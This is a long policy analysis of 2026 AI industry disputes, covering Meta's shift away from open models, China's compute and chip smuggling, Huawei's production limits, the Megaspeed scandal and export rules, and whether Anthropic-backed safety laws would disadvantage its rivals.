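Some of Zuckerberg's staff want more than this. In July, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, asked the US government to create a framework for slowing AI development.

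### How Meta became less open

Meta's own record used to be its best argument for openness. LeCun recalled at VivaTech that the company's leaders had debated every week whether to release Llama 2, and that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had argued hard for releasing it. Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Many start-ups then built products on the model.

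The change began in the summer of 2025. Zuckerberg's letter on "personal superintelligence", reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), promised to empower everyone but said that Meta would be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta hired a new research team and began building models that it could keep proprietary and charge for. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes Llama as apparently heading for retirement. Meta drew LeCun's laboratory into its short-term projects, and talk of restricting what the lab's scientists could publish helped persuade him to leave.

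In August 2026 Zuckerberg promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and later Muse Spark Open, but not those of Muse Wonder, its best model.

Zuckerberg can defend this by saying he promised people access to superintelligence, not the model's files. His essay describes free versions for billions of users and an auction for those who want to pay for more. This would spread the benefits widely, but control much less so. A person who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer decides, while a user of Muse Wonder depends on Meta to keep offering it on acceptable terms. Meta would then be in much the same position as the companies Zuckerberg criticises.

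Zuckerberg also disagrees with Huang about China. He called the chip export controls successful and wanted to continue them, but he opposed restricting Americans' use of foreign open models. Both positions suit Meta, because chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and a ban on their open models might set a precedent for banning Meta's.

### The charge of a race to the bottom

In November Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a writer at the magazine *The Argument*, extended the criticism of Zuckerberg's ideas to Zuckerberg himself. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) contrasts him with Altman and Amodei, who spent the 2010s worrying publicly about runaway AI. Zuckerberg spent those years building social networks that, Yank-Jacobs writes, inflamed politics and addicted teenagers. He also changed his principles as the political mood changed, promising in 2018 to police abuse on Facebook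 and defending "free expression" a year later. Yank-Jacobs finds it absurd for him to preach decentralisation when Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute.

The more important part of the critique is about competition. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company with both the best models and the highest safety standards forces its rivals to match those standards. Yank-Jacobs argues that this fails if a major competitor can gain ground by putting speed and scale first. Meta could not gain ground this way while its models were poor, but Muse Wonder made it strong enough to pressure its rivals. Zuckerberg also had influence in Washington, where he had drafted the voluntary safety statement that AI executives signed in September.

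The best answer is that checks and balances are meant for people who can't be trusted, so if Zuckerberg is as unreliable as Yank-Jacobs thinks, that is a reason to keep AI out of the hands of a few executives, including him. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) takes this view, and calls him the last person anyone should trust to deliver open, decentralized AI. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future likewise told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta. Altman and Amodei have worried about AI for a long time, but that doesn't make it safe to give them unchecked power either.

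This answer defends the case for many independent developers and open models better than it defends Meta's own conduct. It also does not refute Yank-Jacobs's point about competition, because more developers can check one another's power and still push one another to release models too soon.

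## Do chip sales to China help or harm the American lead?

Amodei and Huang disagree about selling chips to China partly because they disagree about how much compute China has and how much Huawei can add to it. Outside researchers have estimated most of the quantities in dispute, including how many chips smugglers have brought in. Their estimates are rough but good enough to test some of each man's claims.

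### How much compute China has

Researchers compare chips of different generations by converting them into H100 equivalents. They divide the number of operations a chip can do each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one because it is as fast as an H100 by this measure and differs mainly in its memory. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, counts as about half.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Its analyst added up the chips Chinese companies got through each route, using company filings where available and simulations otherwise.

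| How China gets the compute | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Renting chips in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

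The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, so China could use roughly one in seven. The rest of the world had about six times as much compute as China, or ten times if the rented chips are counted in the countries where they are located. Those ratios are close to Parrack's nine to one and far below the hundred to one that Huang gave in his April interview. China is well behind, but it has enough compute to train strong models, as Huang says.

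A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He admits that this method involves a lot of guessing, and that both estimates could be wrong and agree by luck.

H100 equivalents are also a flawed measure because they count arithmetic speed and ignore memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents, but the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for running a trained model. The total therefore probably understates China's capacity to serve users and overstates its capacity to train models.

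### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives a higher figure for smuggling than ChinaTalk does. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. It first added up all the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips a dealer sells in a year, which gave about 700,000.

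Nobody knows what share of the smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If every allegation were true, 80% detection would imply a total of about 375,000 H100 equivalents, and 10% would imply 3 million. Facing the same problem earlier, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000.

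In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China, according to the firm's data. (Dylan Patel is not the podcaster who interviewed Huang.) If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the smuggled chips probably match the computing power of more H100s than that. The 1.1 million figure falls in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, but SemiAnalysis was writing eleven months after the period Epoch AI covered, and smuggling may have continued for much of that time.

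Most of the firm's evidence is available only to paying subscribers, but the public part comes from trade statistics. Chinese customs record 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap could be innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of a machine full of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a similar mismatch, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. These records make large-scale smuggling very likely, but they don't establish how many of the machines held restricted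 chips.

### Renting chips and making do with fewer

Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, and those that could do so had no need to smuggle them. ChinaTalk estimates that these rentals are China's largest single source of compute. Much of this compute is in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has access to a large Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Data centres in the region can hold Nvidia's best chips, which no company may ship to China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because data takes time to travel that far. The delay seems a weak obstacle, because the chips that must constantly exchange data during training sit in the same building, and the developer in Beijing mostly has to start the job and collect the result.

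Smuggled and rented chips together make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total. Chinese developers also learned to get more out of the chips they had, as DeepSeek did with the weakened H800. Huawei connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Tom's Hardware reports that its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 processors and draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. This supports Huang's point that a country with spare electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

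However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia Blackwell. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates that it takes 4.5 to 5.1 chips from Huawei's latest series. Better algorithms alone do not close the gap with the United States, because American developers can use them too, on more chips.

### What limits Huawei

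Huawei's output has grown quickly. In 2024 it reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The projected increase for 2026 is close to the yearly doubling Huang described for the Chinese industry as a whole.

But the 1.5 million chips provide only as much compute as 880,000 H100s, and Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

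A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, could probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could produce tens of millions a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips. But each processor needs this fast memory beside it, and China's memory makers are only beginning to produce it. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the American ban of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

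Huawei is short of advanced memory. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in its 2026 output use advanced memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower type, which suits them to processing a user's prompt but not to generating the answer. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese advanced memory alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia might make nearly 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11 million.

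Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than four times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has.

Software is Huawei's other weakness, and export controls may be helping to fix it. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. But Epoch AI also describes how Huawei could catch up. Developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and they find faults in its software and help correct them, which makes the chips more attractive to other developers. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way. The effect is small so far, but it is the one Huang warns about.

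### Whether the controls created China's chip industry

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, goes further than Huang in his case against export controls. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that the United States is building the rival it fears by forcing Chinese companies to buy from local suppliers. He rejects the idea that AI is a weapon or that its development is a race with a finish line. He thinks the United States leads in digital technology because its companies compete in open markets, and that closing off those markets will weaken those companies.

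Mueller points to the $47 billion fund that China launched in May 2024 to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. It was China's third such fund, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. The controls therefore cannot have created China's ambition, though they may well have made it more urgent.

China's response when the United States relaxed its rules also suggests that it wants its own chip industry very badly. It resisted the H20 in 2025 and then did something similar with the H200, turning away legal chips during a shortage. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s it had licences for, and that H200s made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. This weakens both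 Huang's hope that sales will keep China dependent on American technology and the argument that legal sales would flood China with compute, since Beijing may not let the chips in.

Mueller acknowledges Beijing's resistance but argues that it supports his case. He distinguishes the Communist Party, which wants self-sufficiency, from Chinese companies, which were happy to buy American chips. He says Washington advances the party's goal by cutting those companies off. There is evidence for the distinction. Tom's Hardware reports that many Chinese companies still press for Nvidia hardware, especially for training, even though Chinese chips have become easier to get.

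Mueller and Huang have a stronger argument about chips than about the machines and memory used to make them. A ban on Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, but a ban on advanced chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. While the second ban holds, much of the extra demand cannot increase Huawei's output, though it still brings Huawei money and experience. A government could in principle let China buy finished chips while withholding the machines and memory needed to make them, but Amodei would withhold the chips as well.

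Mueller also compares the chip controls to the American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government abandoned that attempt after businesses and civil society revolted, and he credits the retreat with making the internet more secure. But anyone can copy encryption software for free, whereas advanced chips come from a handful of factories. Controls on chips are therefore much easier to enforce, although the smuggling estimates show that many chips still get through.

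### One million H200s

A simple calculation shows which of these estimates matters most. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, or 320,000 a year. The calculation assumes that Nvidia sells China either 320,000 or one million H200s in 2028. The low case for Huawei's output that year assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese advanced memory, and the high case assumes the huge smuggling operation that Epoch AI imagined.

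| Huawei's output in 2028 | No H200s | With 320,000 H200s | With 1 million H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 million | 1.32 million (up 32%) | 2 million (up 100%) |
| High | 11 million | 11.32 million (up 3%) | 12 million (up 9%) |

The figures are in H100 equivalents and leave out other Chinese chipmakers, rented chips and smuggled Nvidia chips. Under the low assumption, a million H200s would double China's new supply, and the ratio of Nvidia's total output to that supply would fall from about 100 to 50. Under the high assumption, the ratio would fall only from nine to eight. Counting the 2.8 million H100 equivalents China already has would make the effect smaller in both cases, but it would still be nearly four times as large under the low assumption as under the high one.

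Huawei's output also determines whether Huang is right that American sales hold Huawei back. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, as it probably can during a shortage, an H200 sale adds to China's compute without taking a customer from Huawei. If Huawei has plenty of chips, some H200 buyers would otherwise have bought its Ascend chips, so the sales add less compute and do more to slow Huawei.

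Epoch AI calls the high assumption implausible for 2028. The estimates favour Amodei until about that year, because China is short of compute, Huawei cannot fill the gap, and a million H200s would make a large difference. They support him less towards 2030, when Chinese memory production may have caught up. Like Amodei's own case, the answer therefore depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it takes until the mid-2030s, the sales would do less harm, and keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software might have some value.

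The calculation does not show how much extra compute is worth to a country. A million more chips might let China train a better model, or might mostly let it serve more users of an existing one. Huang's claim that China has already passed the dangerous threshold is about what models can do, so counting chips cannot test it.

### Megaspeed

Smuggling became a political scandal in November 2026. The scandal centres on Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia inspected the company's sites and found equipment equal to about 86,000 processors. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI's estimate allows that none did.

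*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, long before the scandal. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has a separate case about possible false declarations in server purchases.

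American officials allege that a network linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, moved about 240,000 restricted chips worth $7.5 billion into China, much more than the gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Faisal (2026), in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network*, summarises the *Financial Times* investigation that reported the allegation. Some companies in the network could buy Nvidia chips legally, others abroad passed Nvidia's checks, and an underground route carried the hardware and the money. If most of the chips were H100s and H200s, as Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports, their compute would equal more than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Faisal found no report of charges against Huang.

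Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with her. American officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the suspicion baseless, and Singapore says its own investigation has nothing to do with espionage. Huang says he did not know of the suspicion until the *New York Times* reported it in November, and that he does not believe he gave her sensitive information about the company.

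Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. By his account, reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), President Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China under its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The halt may have been a response to political pressure, and it is not evidence that legal H200 sales had gone wrong. The smuggling allegations concern chips that companies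 moved to China without a licence, mostly through Southeast Asia.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS changed the rules within days of Huang's resignation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the two most relevant changes. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions.

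On paper, this rule closes off much of what had been China's largest source of compute. ChinaTalk's best estimate for rented chips was more than twice its estimate for smuggled ones, so the rule could deprive China of more compute than a complete end to smuggling would. But Chinese companies may find other providers to rent from. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. They also cite Korean reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

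Ten days before the new rule took effect, BIS postponed another tightening of controls for two more months (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The postponed rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, which matters when smugglers work through networks of related firms. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes universities that obtained chips despite being on the blacklist themselves.

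Mueller had argued that controls on computing power cannot work without covering more and more of the digital economy. The November rule partly supports his argument. The policy began with chip shipments to China, but it now covers who may rent a server in Johor and treats Singapore and Brazil as places that need monitoring.

### Huang before the Senate

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee for about three hours, two days after House members questioned him in private for more than eleven hours. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. He had long denied this and had never admitted it in public before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

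Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Nvidia sells to computer makers, which build the chips into servers and sell those to data centres. Huang told senators that the final users are often "not my customers". He said Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when it would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes.

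Accounts of the testimony differ about when Huang learned of the problem. NPR reports that he knew in 2024 of the government's investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he first learned in 2025 that it might be. If NPR is right, he already knew of the investigation when Nvidia ridiculed Anthropic's smuggling claims in the spring of 2025, though he could still have believed that the investigators were mistaken.

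In Hendrix's transcript, Senator Warren accuses Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China. His admission shows that the earlier denials were wrong, but not that he knew they were. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang also confirmed that Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's ballroom a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales. Warren treats the gift as part of a corruption scandal. The timing looks bad, but it does not show that the gift bought the decision.

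The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Some senators want to question Nvidia's board as well.

Nvidia's main technical measure against smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, software that helps confirm where a chip is and what it is. Nvidia says its expanded programme will cover more than 100,000 deployed processors, a small number compared with the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expected the company to ship in 2026. Huang conceded that some customers and countries may refuse the software.

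### Whether smuggling is a reason to sell

The scandal proved Anthropic right about smuggling but did much less to settle whether the United States should openly sell older chips to China. Senator Katie Britt called such sales "totally unacceptable" at the hearing. Huang continued to support them, provided the government permits them.

Enforcement is one argument for his position. The government can test and tax a licensed H200 and knows who bought it, which is not true of a smuggled chip. Epoch AI found that smuggling increased when the United States banned the H20 in April 2025, and that black-market demand seemed to fall once it lifted the ban. Legal sales might therefore replace some illegal ones, but the H200 would not satisfy buyers who want the B200. That was the chip Chinese buyers most wanted from smugglers in 2025, and it has about two and a half times the computing power of an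 H200.

Export controls can substantially limit China's supply of chips even when some are smuggled in. If China had been free to buy a tenth of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, it would have gained 2.3 million H100 equivalents in one year, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Smugglers also charge up to twice the normal price, and Nvidia does not service smuggled chips.

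The new rule has a drawback that earlier estimates did not include. Data centres in Malaysia or Brazil that now have to wait for American licences have a reason to look for another supplier, and Huang expects Huawei to spread this way. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for China, so it has few to offer them. If its output grows by 2030 as much as Epoch AI thinks possible, those customers will have a real alternative.

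## Who would gain from the rules Anthropic supports?

Sacks, LeCun and Nvidia have all accused Anthropic of wanting laws that would hurt its competitors. This accusation is easier to test than most claims about motive because the texts of those laws are public, and so are two letters in which Anthropic commented on one of them.

The most relevant texts are three pieces of state legislation and one federal proposal. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later over concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). SB 53, a milder successor, took effect in California in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal regime, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June alongside Amodei's essay on policy.

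### What the four texts require

All four set a threshold for the number of calculations used to train a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of 10^26 calculations at about $100 million. Early in 2025, fewer than ten developers seemed to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^25 calculations.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended in 2026) | Anthropic's federal proposal (June 2026) |
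|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The same as SB 53 | Developers above 10^25 that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety plan and risk assessments | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours | Safety plan, risk report every six months, outside evaluation, security programme; an agency could block models |
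| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | No figure, but rises with global revenue and repeat violations |
| Anthropic's position | Against the July 2024 draft; cautiously favourable in August | Endorsed it | Helped to pass it, according to Amodei | Wrote it |

### Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047

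In July 2024 Anthropic told a California Assembly committee that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it (Anthropic, 2024). The draft would have created a state agency to write safety guidance and let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before anyone was harmed. Anthropic wanted to remove the agency from the bill and let each company decide what its plan contained. The state could then act in advance only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a company would share the liability if its poor plan had contributed.

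Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and for narrower protection of whistleblowers. It wanted to delete both a duty on cloud companies to check who their large customers were and a rule on uniform prices for compute and AI models.

Most of these changes would have lowered compliance costs for every developer the bill covered, so a company hoping to burden its rivals with paperwork would have had little reason to ask for them. Deleting the pricing rule might have left Anthropic freer to charge customers different prices, although Anthropic was right that the rule had little to do with catastrophes.

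The liability proposal would have measured a developer's plan against best practice, and Anthropic had written the industry's first such plan. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed, courts would likewise have considered whether a developer's plan was inferior to those of developers with comparable models. Courts might therefore have judged Anthropic's rivals partly by Anthropic's own methods.

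The legislature accepted many of the changes and dropped the agency, but kept the 72-hour deadline and the checks on cloud customers. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom, in a letter signed by Amodei, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It called the burden feasible "for companies like ours". The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which counts against a critic who reads that phrase as an admission that other companies could not bear the burden.

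In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it had no licensing regime. Google and Meta, which could afford to comply at least as easily as Anthropic, raised concerns, and OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

Anthropic's letters are consistent with a company that wanted some law on catastrophic risk and wanted that law to be easy on companies like itself. They give little support to Sacks's version of the charge, that Anthropic wants heavy rules that keep small companies out.

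### The disclosure laws cost little

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The law requires developers to publish information and report incidents, and it also protects whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. For example, they don't have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

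Companies below $500 million in annual revenue are also exempt from the fines, because the penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) applies only to large frontier developers. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, a $1 million fine would cost it about 15 minutes of revenue. A company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold would lose about 18 hours of revenue. The flat fine is proportionally harder on the smaller company, but neither would leave the market over it.

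Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold relieved medium-sized companies, Anthropic's most likely challengers, and Amodei says Anthropic itself had proposed an early version of the exemption. SB 53 therefore fits the public-interest account much better than capture. Anthropic does gain a little, because its rivals have to publish the kind of safety plan it had already adopted voluntarily.

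New York weakened its law in a similar way. The original RAISE Act required safety protocols before release and yearly safety reviews (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version in March (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The original act counted developers as large if they had spent $100 million on compute (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

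The final RAISE Act still includes two features that Anthropic had opposed in SB 1047. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and that a new state office can write further rules. This suggests that Anthropic did not dictate the law. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the company had helped pass it and a similar law in Illinois, but he did not say which version the company had supported or what changes it had sought. The RAISE Act is consistent with a public purpose, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives either way.

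### Who would bear the cost

The thresholds leave out most AI companies. Under the RAISE Act, a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer at all, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Three imaginary companies show how far each rule reaches:

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE | Anthropic's federal proposal |
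|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $30 million in revenue that builds on Claude | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| A challenger that spent $150 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 calculations, earns $50 million a year and spends $1.5 billion a year on research | Full duties | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| An open-weight developer with a model of 5 × 10^25 calculations and $600 million a year in AI revenue | No duties | No duties | Full duties |
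| Anthropic | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The start-up, the kind of company Sacks usually says he wants to protect, bears no direct cost under any of the rules. Anthropic's proposal would impose full duties on the other two imaginary companies, partly because its compute threshold is a tenth of the states' and partly because a company could qualify through its research spending alone.

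Counting research spending makes sense for safety because a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on a developer's size may miss important companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But the research test would also cover a rich newcomer that had barely begun selling its product. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup" with $500 million in revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising start-ups might reach that level.

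Paperwork costs would not stop such companies. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. That law is broader than Anthropic's proposal and also covers much smaller companies. Even if complying with Anthropic's proposal cost ten times €400,000, that would be less than 1% of a $1 billion research budget.

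### From disclosure to blocking

A rule that requires approval before release delays a developer as well as costing it money. If officials took three months to examine each new model, the imaginary challenger would spend about $375 million on research while it waited, with very little revenue. Anthropic would also have to wait, but it could keep selling its existing models, which brought in about $8 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. If the rule gave officials wide discretion, the company with better lawyers and more contacts in Washington would gain a further advantage.

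Anthropic's framework is milder than Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration suggests. A developer would not need permission before each release, but it would publish test results with the model and regularly give an outside evaluator access. The regulator could step in if the developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

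Anthropic presents these powers as options, along with several ways of limiting them. The agency might have to go to court, for instance, and might not be allowed to act on its own opinion of the risk. This answers part of Sacks's objection about long queues, though Congress could easily write a stricter law.

Developers could still have to wait for evaluators. According to the framework, a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist, yet every covered developer would need an evaluator within six months of the law's passage. Anthropic has already invited evaluators in, while a newcomer might have to compete for their time. Government or pooled funding could increase the number of evaluators and would partly settle who pays them. The framework also suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one.

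Another provision would set up channels for developers to report attempts to distil their models. A distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety reason to discourage copying. The provision would also help Anthropic protect a very expensive product from cheap imitations.

Other parts of the framework are hard to explain as attempts at capture. Existing models would get no special protection, and developers who complied with the law could still be sued. Anthropic also asked Congress to leave state laws in force unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strictest measures in the framework. That month, two members of Congress released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). A company that wanted a comfortable relationship with one regulator would probably have preferred that draft. Anthropic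 has instead urged states to pass tougher laws.

The evidence on the federal proposal therefore fits both accounts. Most of the text serves a plausible public purpose and also restrains Anthropic. But the company would gain from the shortage of evaluators, the protection against copying and, most of all, the effect on open models.

### Developers who cannot recall their models

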